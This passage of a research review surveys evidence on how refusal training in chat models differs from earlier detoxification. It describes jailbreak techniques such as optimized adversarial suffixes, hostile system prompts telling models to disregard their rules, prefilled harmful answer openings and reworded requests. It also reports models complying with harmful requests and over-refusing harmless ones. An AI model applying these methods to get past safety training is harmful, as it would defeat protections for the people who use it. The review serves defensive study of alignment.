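Developers of dialogue systems mostly relied on people to write adversarial prompts. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers tried to draw offensive messages from a bot and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe, which gave the developers examples for making the system more robust. For its dialogue model *LaMDA* (2022), Google asked workers to say something provocative on every turn for five to ten exchanges. Such tests cover what a hostile person would plausibly type, which leaves out strings of six unrelated tokens.

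### Weak searches against chat models

By 2023 there were chat models with enough safety training to make a search worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues ran two of the leading search methods against three models. They let the program choose up to 30 tokens in the user's message, before or after an ordinary question, and aimed to make the reply begin with one to three toxic tokens. An attack succeeded if the toxic word appeared in the reply. The stronger method had these success rates:

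| | Chosen tokens before the question | Chosen tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% |

The weaker method never exceeded 16%. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, looks robust in both columns, and the fall from 61% to 8% suggests that the fine-tuning helped. But LLaMA had no safety training and still scored only 2% when the chosen tokens came before the question. A low score can therefore mean that the search could not control the output with tokens placed far from it. A few of the successes also meant little, as when Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

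To find out whether attacks failed because the models were robust or because the searches were weak, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which every case had a known solution. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but the right earlier text can make it write a closing bracket instead. For each of many passages, the researchers tried up to a million earlier texts and noted the rarest token that any of them produced. They then tested whether the search methods could find text that produced the same token. The stronger method solved 11% of the cases and the weaker one 3%. When the methods could choose ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%.

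This result weakens any claim of safety based on a failed search from that period. He and Glass's improvement may also be smaller than it appeared, since their hit rates could have fallen partly because the remaining inputs were harder for their program to find.

Searches over images gave clearer results than searches over text. A program can adjust an image smoothly towards its goal because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but in text it can only replace one word with another. The image search produced toxic output every time against open models that accept both images and text, including one built on an RLHF-trained model. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break text-only chat models too. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published a stronger method, which finds strings that make chat models comply when a user adds them to a harmful request.

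### The text that each search makes likely

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) describes how Zou and colleagues adapted their method from the one Wallace and colleagues published in 2019. The important difference is that Wallace and colleagues raised the probability of the racist statements themselves, while Zou and colleagues raised the probability of an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help and repeats the request. That sentence contains no harmful information, and the search never has to specify the harmful content that follows it.

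Carlini and colleagues chose a target between these two. Like the 2019 search, theirs aimed for toxic words, but only for the first few words of the reply, because they had found that a reply beginning with abuse usually continues with it.

An agreeable opening is a good target for a chat model because refusal training acts mainly on the first words of an answer. It would have been a poor target for GPT-2, because in web text a promise to help is no sign that abuse will follow. The 2023 search therefore works by changing whether the model refuses or complies, a decision that a base model never makes, and this is good evidence for claim 4. It also supports claim 1, because the target contains none of the harmful content. When a model goes on to give a competent harmful answer, the knowledge must have survived refusal training.

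Success is harder to measure when an attack aims for agreement, because a reply can contain an offer of help and still be useless. Early tests of these attacks searched the reply for stock phrases. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama Guard, a classifier that labels answers as harmful or safe, but they did not check whether the answers were relevant or useful. The 2019 experiment avoided this problem because its target was the harmful text, which a reader could see in the output.

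### Whether one string works on many models

Wallace and colleagues' string also worked on a GPT-2 three times as large, which wrote explicitly racist text 58% of the time. Both models were trained on the same web pages, so they could be expected to share the associations the string exploits. Zou and colleagues went much further, claiming that strings found on small open chat models also work on other companies' models, including commercial ones. If so, anyone with modest computing power could attack a system without access to its weights.

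Meade and colleagues tested this on 13 open models from 2023 and early 2024. They reran the search three times on each combination of models that Zou and colleagues had found most productive, and measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers. Some strings worked on models that had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on example answers. The strings mostly failed on models with preference training (the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families), and for three of these models the average rise was zero.

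Even direct search had little effect on the preference-trained models. Strings that Meade and colleagues optimized on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points. Strings optimized on the 7-billion-parameter version did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter one, or vice versa, although both belong to the same model family.

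In a comparison close to a controlled experiment, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on conversations with answers written by Llama 2's chat model. Across five sets of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the chat model. But the search got past the copy's refusals within its first few steps, while it mostly failed against the chat model. The five benchmarks could not reveal this difference in resistance. The comparison is some of the best evidence for claim 3 in a chat model.

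The comparison does not isolate preference training, because the original had longer and more varied safety training than the copy. It also does not prove that the original was secure. Each search stopped after 24 hours, many of those on preference-trained models had found nothing by then, and Meade and colleagues do not rule out strings that would work. Carlini and colleagues' test with known answers is a reason to take that caveat seriously.

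A larger experiment supports the caveat. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran the search 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small chat models, producing 10,000 strings per model. Some strings for Llama 2 worked on requests they had not been optimized for, including some that failed on their own request. Strings also transferred between models, but those from Llama 3.2, the harder target, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama.

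These findings are compatible with Meade and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different things. Meade and colleagues found that a typical run of the search does not yield a string that works on most other models. Ball and colleagues generated enough strings to find the unusual ones that do. Those unusual strings matter more to a developer worried about a determined attacker, who needs only one and can share it with others.

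Ball and colleagues also found that the similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string for one worked on the other. They could predict success better from how far the string moved the model's internal state away from the pattern that normally accompanies refusal. This fits the change of target, since a string that weakens refusal in general need not depend on the subject of the request. Transfer between chat models may therefore have a different cause from transfer between the two GPT-2 models, which shared training data but had no refusal to weaken.

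Similar weights do not guarantee transfer either. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence that adds a small trained component to an existing chat model. Strings optimized on either the original or the defended model almost never worked on the other, although some strings did transfer between models with different architectures. Because the defence is meant to frustrate this kind of search, the result is a poor guide to what ordinary retraining would do.

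Transfer to commercial systems is harder to judge because a company can patch its model against published strings, or put filters around it, without telling anyone. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 that Zou and colleagues had reported and found little transfer to GPT-4, but they drew no firm conclusion from either result.

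## Tests of chat models on requests and on continuations

A simple test of claim 4 is to give a chat model text to continue instead of a request. If refusal training mainly teaches the model which requests to refuse, it may continue half a sentence from a web page much as a base model would. If the training suppresses harmful text itself, as detoxification does, the form of the prompt should matter less.

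### InstructGPT under three instructions

OpenAI ran an early version of this test on a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse them. Ouyang and colleagues took 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with about as many mild ones as abusive ones. They had GPT-3 and InstructGPT complete each opening with no added instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as offensive as possible. The table gives the average Perspective API score of the completions from the 175-billion-parameter models. The middle row is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first step of InstructGPT's training.

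| | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Each model wrote one completion per opening, always choosing the most likely next token. These scores are therefore not comparable with toxicity probabilities, which depend on the worst of 25 samples.

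Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3, so training on human preferences had not detoxified it, but it had made the model more responsive to instructions. Switching from the respectful instruction to the offensive one raised the average toxicity score by 0.05 for GPT-3, 0.06 for the supervised model and 0.20 for InstructGPT, so most of the extra responsiveness came from reinforcement learning. Responsiveness also depended on model size. Under the offensive instruction, the InstructGPT model with 6 billion parameters averaged 0.512, while the one with 1.3 billion averaged 0.263, only slightly above the 0.250 of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

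Human raters scored completions of 1,729 openings with and without the respectful instruction, and their judgements matched the automatic scores. They rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the instruction and about equally toxic without it. They rated the supervised model least toxic of all, but they also found its continuations the least plausible and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate text, which would be an easy way to score well on toxicity.

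Whether the training made the model more or less toxic than GPT-3 therefore depended on one line in the prompt. This makes sense because the training rewarded doing what the user asked, and Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm in their training data. For GPT-2, a hostile context raised toxicity because abusive openings predict abusive continuations. InstructGPT wrote very toxic text even after mild openings if the instruction called for it, so matching the tone of the opening cannot explain the increase. The instruction was a new way for context to bring out a behaviour, and this effect appeared before anyone had trained the model to refuse.

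### Refusal-trained models with text to continue

The *DecodingTrust* (2023) team ran the same benchmark on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from March 2023 that did refuse some requests. They used about 1,200 toxic openings that Gehman and colleagues had marked as especially likely to draw abuse, and 1,200 non-toxic ones. The models wrote 25 continuations of each, up to 150 tokens long. In one condition, the system prompt (a message that sets the assistant's role before the user's message) was the standard one, which describes a helpful assistant. In the other, the system prompt and the user's message both told the model to disregard its usual rules and encouraged it to be offensive. These are the toxicity probabilities, with the largest GPT-3 for comparison:

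| | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, standard system prompt | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, standard system prompt | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, hostile system prompt | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4, hostile system prompt | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3's 100% means little because Gehman and colleagues chose those openings for their tendency to draw toxic text from base models. Refusal-trained models with a standard system prompt were toxic far less often than GPT-3 on the non-toxic openings, which are a fairer comparison. These models did not revert to writing like a base model when given text to continue.

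That result counts against the simplest version of claim 4, but less than it appears to, because the user's message still asked the model to continue the text, and the model could decline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes declined to continue toxic openings on the grounds that they contained offensive language. Refusal seems to have extended from requests like "tell me how to do this" to requests like "continue this".

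Under the hostile system prompt, GPT-4 wrote something toxic for 100% of the non-toxic openings, compared with 31% for GPT-3. If the prompt had merely undone the safety training, GPT-4 should have been about as toxic as GPT-3. Instead, like InstructGPT, it was obeying an instruction that a base model would mostly have ignored. The result supports claims 1 and 2, since the model already had the ability and the context brought it out, but the prompt worked through instruction following, which detoxified models did not have. It also required control of the system prompt, which ordinary users of a chat product usually lack.

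Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) came closer to pure continuation in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. They collected 425,000 openings in 17 languages, mostly from web pages and averaging about 400 tokens, and ran 62 models on a sample of them. They put the openings in each chat model's required format without adding an instruction, so the model received a fragment of a web page as though a user had typed it. Base models averaged a toxicity score of 0.281. Models that had learned to follow instructions scored 0.40 standard deviations below base models, and models with preference training scored 0.43 below them, so the two kinds of tuned model barely differed. The choice between DPO and three other methods of preference training made no noticeable difference.

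If instruction tuning alone accounts for most of the reduction, then much of the apparent effect of safety training on these scores may come from a change of task. A model that has learned to answer messages treats a web fragment as a message instead of continuing it. The averages can't settle this because they pool different models with different training data.

Jain and colleagues also measured the correlation between the toxicity of the opening and that of the output. It was 0.65 for base models, 0.49 for preference-trained models and 0.44 for instruction-tuned models. Among the most toxic openings, it fell to 0.16 for preference-trained models and 0.18 for instruction-tuned models. A weak correlation could mean that the outputs were uniformly clean or uniformly abusive, but their low average toxicity makes the first more likely. So naturally hostile openings affected the output of tuned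 models less than that of base models, which limits claim 2 in the same way that Welbl and colleagues' combined filters did.

In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) detoxified two instruction-following chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They tried fine-tuning on dialogues that argue against hate speech and, separately, reinforcement learning with a hate-speech classifier as the reward model. On 5,549 toxic openings, fine-tuning lowered RedPajama's share of toxic outputs from 13% to 9%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 10%. Falcon's fell from 10% to 8% with either method.

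Their published examples are more informative than these small changes. One prompt is a crude insult about a woman. Before fine-tuning, RedPajama's continuation insulted her further. After fine-tuning, its output was a reply to the speaker, saying that a difference of opinion does not justify the insult, and this scored as less toxic. A low score on a continuation benchmark may therefore mean that the model did something other than continue the text.

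Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also changed the models differently. Scalena and colleagues estimated how much each word of the opening influenced each word of the output. After fine-tuning, the influence spread more evenly over the opening. Reinforcement learning left this pattern roughly unchanged, although it reduced toxicity almost as much as fine-tuning did. They describe this result as preliminary.

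Later tests on open models show that instruction tuning reduces toxic output but does not eliminate it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 responded to the toxic *DecodingTrust* openings with toxic text more than 98% of the time, and that the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B did so less often. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, and found that between 34% and 40% of the outputs were toxic. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

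### Unrecognized harm and unfamiliar forms

A chat model may continue an abusive opening because it does not recognize the abuse, or because its training never taught it to decline when the abuse comes as text to continue. These problems would need different fixes, since better recognition would not help in the second case.

Base models write undesirable text only partly because they fail to recognize it. The largest GPT-2 could usually recognize such text in Schick and colleagues' test, but it also wrote such text readily. Nothing in its training connected the two abilities. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) makes a related distinction for chat models. A model should refuse a malicious user who seeks harmful knowledge, but it can also produce offensive or biased language when the user intended no harm. In the second case, there may be no harmful request to recognize.

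The two kinds of failure also need different measures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning Mistral and Llama models on general instructions and then sending them harmful requests. It treats failing to refuse and writing toxic text as separate concepts, because two answers can both fulfil a harmful request and differ greatly in toxicity. Jain and colleagues scored the same English outputs with Perspective API and with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The scores were strongly correlated (0.78), but Perspective API was better at catching explicit abuse, while Llama Guard caught subtler unsafe content. The correlation would probably be weaker on answers to harmful requests, since instructions for a crime can be worded politely.

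A clean experiment would present the same harmful content to one model as a request, as an opening to continue, and as a text to classify. If the model classified the content correctly and refused the request but continued the opening, the problem would be what its training covered. Jain and colleagues came closest to this when they compared their web openings with a sample of real messages from users to chat models. The web text drew more toxic output, and they suggest that preference training protects models better against what users type than against naturally occurring toxic text, as claim 4 predicts. But they chose their web pages so that half scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, and the openings were unusually long, so the difference may have little to do with form.

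Comparing figures from different papers also does not show whether these models are safer on requests or on continuations. Wei and colleagues sent GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 32 harmful requests without any attack, and each model answered one of them, or 3%. In the *DecodingTrust* experiment, about 31% of the toxic openings drew at least one toxic continuation from the same two models. But Wei and colleagues took one answer per request, while *DecodingTrust* sampled 25 continuations per opening. The share of individual continuations that were toxic could be between about 1% and 31%, depending on whether each of those openings drew one toxic continuation or 25.

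Better evidence comes from requests in which the user doesn't state the harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering). When the harmful aim was explicit, every response was safe. When the model had to infer the aim from scattered information, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. The model must usually have inferred the aim to give an unsafe answer, so it seems able to infer an aim without refusing as it would if the aim were stated. It is less clear whether it recognized the inferred aim as harmful.

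### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the best-known explanation of such failures. They propose two causes, both of which arise because developers train a chat model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to refuse some of them.

They call the first cause competing objectives. A prompt can put the three goals in conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or writing very unlikely text. The model then sometimes complies. The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand and answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

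Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing attacks around them and trying the attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which were leading models at the time. Their main set of 32 requests came from the companies' own safety testing. Getting the models to answer these was hard because the developers had used such requests to improve them. The researchers also had GPT-4 generate a second set of 317, kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly, and did not look at this set until they had collected the results. Attackers could use only the chat interface and could not change the system prompt. The researchers labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

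At least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each of the 32 requests for each of the three models. Only the three best attacks were tried on the 317 held-out requests, and at least one succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% to Claude. It is realistic to assume that an attacker can try several methods, but these figures overstate the danger of any single method. Most individual attacks succeeded on fewer than half of the 32 requests, and combinations of simple attacks did best.

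Two comparisons support the idea that competing objectives played a part. Wei and colleagues took two attacks that each relied on a particular instruction and replaced that instruction with one that did not discourage refusal. Against GPT-4, one attack fell from 7 successes out of 32 to 2, and the other from 8 to none. The numbers are small, and the researchers describe their confirmation as indirect because the companies kept the models' weights and training data private.

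GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to interpret requests in one unusual format, so the attack that relied on it almost never worked. GPT-4 could interpret the format and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The more capable model was thus more vulnerable to this attack, which is evidence of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not fix the problem, because each new ability adds inputs that safety training has to cover. Claude refused every request in the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked.

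*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) later added a third cause, lack of robustness. It attributes competing objectives to overlap between helpful and harmful answers in the training data, and mismatched generalization to pretraining text that lies outside that data. Lack of robustness covers harmful requests that fall within the training data but have too few examples around them, so that small changes to the prompt get through. The difference between no examples and too few is one of degree, but the category is useful for the optimized strings of 2023, which add tokens to a harmful request and leave it in plain words.

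### Which causes already applied to detoxified models

Mismatched generalization has a clear counterpart in detoxification. Gehman and colleagues' non-toxic pretraining used only very clean documents. Such documents can teach a model to write pleasant text, but they contain almost no insults, so the model gets almost no training in continuing one politely. This fits the finding that the method removed the smallest share of toxicity after toxic openings, though part of that pattern may come from the measure.

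The two kinds of model can also be repaired in similar ways. He and Glass lowered their dialogue models' hit rates further by adding paraphrases of the malicious replies to the training data. For chat models, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* showed that rewording harmful requests in a way that refusal training had not covered was often enough to restore compliance, and that a model could learn to refuse the reworded requests when its training data included examples of them. In both cases, training could have covered the gap, but only if the developers had already known about it.

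Languages are a weaker example. Jain and colleagues found that toxicity scores tended to be higher in languages with less training text, and suggested that this is partly because those languages lack safety training. But for GPT-3.5, the average score rose only from 0.197 in the best-resourced languages to 0.216 in the least-resourced, and the share of openings that drew at least one toxic output hardly changed (26% and 27%). The pattern was stronger in BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, so it may have as much to do with pretraining as with safety training.

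Competing objectives applied only partly to detoxified models. Detoxification already involved a conflict between plausible text and clean text, which is why PPLM needed its KL penalty. In Schick and colleagues' example of the half-finished death threat, the plausible continuation prevailed over a clean one. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict in chat models to a similar source. InstructGPT's training objective penalizes divergence from the starting model and includes a term for predicting pretraining text, so safety had to compete with both.

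The other half of the conflict, instruction following, did not exist in detoxified models. Telling GPT-2 to ignore its rules would only have added a sentence to the text it was continuing. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, so an attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. InstructGPT already had this weakness in 2022 without any refusal training, as its score of 0.400 under the offensive instruction shows. So claim 4 is right that chat models differ from detoxified ones, but it attributes too much of the difference to refusal. Instruction following gave context a new kind of influence over the model, which refusal training then had to limit.

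Safety training nevertheless made later chat models much better than the early detoxified models on ordinary prompts. GPT-4 with a standard system prompt had a toxicity probability of 0.3% on non-toxic openings, lower than the 1% that Welbl and colleagues achieved with all their filters, although the models and prompt samples differ. The chat models are most like the earlier ones on prompts that training did not anticipate.

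### Refusing too much

Safety training can also cause over-refusal. For example, a model might decline a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because it shares a verb with requests that a model should decline. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that a model should answer.

As a control, Wei and colleagues also put a harmless request inside each of their attacks. Claude v1.3 refused even this request when it came inside a role-play attack. The training that protected Claude from those attacks had evidently taught it to react to the role-play itself, regardless of the request.

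Over-refusal persists in newer models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* also tested the two safety-tuned reasoning models on XSTest, and warns that stronger safety training may make a model less willing to answer harmless requests. These models gave unsafe responses up to 45% of the time when they had to infer the harmful aim, yet they could also become more reluctant to answer people who had no harmful aim. Over-refusal is also one reason Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI moved to training on outputs instead of requests.

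Detoxification had a similar side effect, reducing coverage of African-American English and of text that mentions minorities. Dialect words and the names of groups served as surface cues for abuse. A chat model can rely on alarming verbs or a familiar style of attack in the same way.

Reliance on surface cues could explain errors in both directions. A model would refuse a harmless request that contains the cue and answer a harmful request that lacks it. This fits the results for both reworded requests and requests whose aims the models had to infer, but it is an inference from separate experiments. A developer might also deliberately accept some over-refusal by setting a low threshold for caution, which would explain it without a misleading cue.

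Detoxification made models worse at whole varieties of language, but a user who saw only a bland continuation that changed the subject might not know this about their dialect. An over-refusal is visible, and the user can often reword the question. But rewording also gets harmful requests past refusal training, so a developer cannot simply make models more tolerant of it. Lowering the threshold for refusal would make a model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Training on examples whose wording is a misleading cue to harm, such as an innocent question with a violent verb or a polite request with a harmful aim, could in principle reduce both errors.

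## Where in the answer refusal training acts

Chat models of 2023 and 2024 refused in nearly identical words. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. This uniformity suggests that refusal training might change little more than the first few words of an answer. The rest could follow without further training, because a model that has begun by apologizing will usually go on to decline.

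Qi and colleagues tested this idea on base models. They started the answer with the opening words of a refusal, let the base model continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. With no opening, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The share fell to 14.4% after "I apologize" and to 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same openings lowered it from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. The chat versions of Llama and Gemma, with no opening supplied, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, so the base models with the five-word opening were about as safe as the chat models.

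A base model learns from web text that instructions rarely come after "I apologize, but I cannot". It can therefore already write a refusal, and training can make it look safe by making a few opening words more likely. This narrows claim 4. Chat models do make a decision that detoxified models did not, but much of that decision may be the choice of opening words.

### Divergence token by token

To find out where training had changed the chat models, Qi and colleagues needed answers that those models would not write themselves. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then gave a chat model and its base model the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and measured how far the two models' predictions for token k diverged:

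divergence at k = KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Suppose that, before the first token of the reply to a harmful request, the chat model gives refusal words a probability of 0.97 and the base model gives them 0.05. If all other words count as one alternative, the KL divergence between the two models is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.05) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.95), or about 2.8. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might give the obvious next word 0.90 and the base model 0.88, so the divergence would be about 0.002.

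For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with perplexity. From the second to the eighth token of a harmful answer, perplexity was about the same under Llama-3-8B-Instruct as under its base model, and sometimes lower. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a related finding that the first refusal word usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal.

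Some of the decline in divergence has nothing to do with safety. Text usually becomes easier to predict as it goes on, and two models cannot disagree much about a word that the preceding text almost determines. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two Llama base models. The probability that the models gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, in both refusals and harmful answers. However, Qi and colleagues later used a different kind of training to raise the divergence at the later positions of the same harmful answers, so it did not have to be low there.

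Qi and colleagues tested behaviour, which is more direct. They prefilled the answers of chat models, meaning that they wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the bare requests, but 42.1% of its answers were harmful after five prefilled tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. Five tokens were enough for most of the increase, and the 0% score on bare requests did not reveal this weakness. This is strong evidence for claim 3.

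### Why training misses the later positions

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.5, the whole answer becomes very unlikely and the model appears safe in an ordinary test. But if someone supplies the first token, the model still produces the rest with probability 0.5.

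Qi and colleagues explain why neither stage of ordinary refusal training changes that second factor. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people, who do not write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers that the model generates itself. Once nearly all of those answers open with a refusal, the reward model has almost no continuations of harmful openings to penalize.

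The failure to recover after a harmful opening comes from the training data, since the objective itself would reward recovery. The ideal result of preference training raises or lowers the base model's probability of each complete response according to its reward. Among responses that share a harmful opening, those that turn back to a refusal should therefore become more likely relative to those that carry on, provided the reward model prefers them. For example, if the base model's odds of turning back are 1 to 99 and the difference in reward multiplies those odds by 150, the ideal model would turn back about 60% of the time. But real training uses a limited number of samples, and hardly any of them contain a harmful opening.

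Lyu and colleagues give another reason why nearly all the correction falls on the opening of a refusal. A token that the model already predicts confidently produces almost no change to the weights, and the rest of a refusal is easy to predict after "I cannot". They prove a version of this for supervised training and DPO. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its later predictions to the weights is at most a constant times √(2ε), and a limited number of small training steps leaves those predictions close to the base model's.

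The proof needs a small ε, but the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. They say their measurements support a softer version of the assumption, because many words can continue an ordinary sentence equally well. The theorem therefore explains why training should favour the opening but does not predict by how much.

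### Two ways to be shallow

Refusal training has a strong effect at the start of an answer and almost none later, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Detoxification was shallow in a different sense, because its effect was weak at every position and a sufficiently hostile context outweighed it. Non-toxic pretraining changed GPT-2's predictions wherever an insult might come next, and PPLM and DExperts adjusted the probabilities of every token. None of these methods treated the start of a continuation differently from the middle, and a base model has no marker that separates the prompt from an answer.

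PPLM's KL penalty limits the divergence at each token separately. Preference training instead penalizes the sum of the divergences over the whole answer, so the model can learn to concentrate almost all of the divergence in the first few tokens if that raises the reward most.

The results after hostile text fit this distinction only roughly. Non-toxic pretraining still made GPT-2 less toxic after a toxic prompt, so part of its effect survived. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal in several chat models fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after a prefilled opening of 25 tokens. The two results are measured on different scales. Gehman and colleagues also scored whole continuations of at most 20 tokens, so their scores cannot show whether the effect of detoxification fades with length. Measuring the divergence between GPT-2 and a detoxified copy at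 each token would show whether it does.

Combining defences removed most of the toxicity on hostile prompts in Welbl and colleagues' experiment. Training a chat model on more ordinary refusals would help much less, because those examples again train the opening of the answer, where refusal is already strong. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals, and it still gave harmful answers 75% of the time after 25 prefilled tokens.

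### Prefilled openings and toxic prompts

A prefilled opening is a chat model's closest equivalent to the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. In both cases, the model continues text it did not write, and the continuation follows that text's tone and direction. A refusal opening likewise steers a base model toward safe answers, which is why Llama-2-7B became much safer when its answers began with an apology.

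A short prefilled opening is better evidence for claim 1 than a toxic prompt, which may only give the model insults to copy. Five tokens of a harmful answer contain very little of its content, so Llama-2-7B-Chat had to supply the rest from what it had learned in pretraining. This advantage shrinks as the opening grows, because an opening of several hundred tokens already contains much of the harmful content.

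Toxic prompts and prefilled openings also affect untreated models differently. A toxic prompt increases toxicity even in plain GPT-2, which has not been detoxified. A prefilled opening matters mostly because it takes a chat model past the few positions where it differs from its base model.

Prefilling also requires more access than the optimized strings of 2023. It requires control over the answer itself, which people have when they run an open model on their own computer. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic also let developers prefill Claude's answers to steer the model. Ordinary users of a chat model write only their own messages, so for them the optimized strings are an indirect way to make the model begin its answer by agreeing.

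### Training a model to turn back

If the later positions lack training, developers can add it. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request, as usual. Otherwise, it first saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. Because the refusal starts in mid-sentence, the resulting text is incoherent, and neither human writers nor the model's own samples would have provided it. To protect ordinary behaviour, the researchers also trained the model to repeat its original answers to harmless requests.

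This table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after the extra training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized strings, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized strings, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at the later positions of harmful answers, as intended. Performance on ordinary requests fell only slightly. On a benchmark of general instructions, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The model also became more resistant to optimized strings, although the training examples contained none, which suggests that these strings work partly by exploiting the weakness of later positions. This improvement was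 much smaller than the one against prefilled openings, so that weakness probably explains only part of the strings' success.

Recovery training reduced the damage from fine-tuning in several cases but did not prevent it. When Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Changing the fine-tuning objective to keep predictions for the first five tokens nearly fixed worked better than recovery training. Harmful fine-tuning then produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the standard objective. This suggests that refusal depends more on the first few tokens than on the rest of the answer.

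Later work found that recovery training does not generalize far beyond the cases it covers. Lyu and colleagues repeated it with harmful openings of 50 tokens. The model gave harmful answers 9.0% of the time after 50 prefilled tokens and 20.9% after 100. When the harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the rates were 22.3% and 34.3%. Training the model to recover from such text at the position where it was most vulnerable reduced these rates to 3.4% and 5.9%. This version resisted ordinary prefilled openings about as well as the original, but it also weakened as those openings grew longer.

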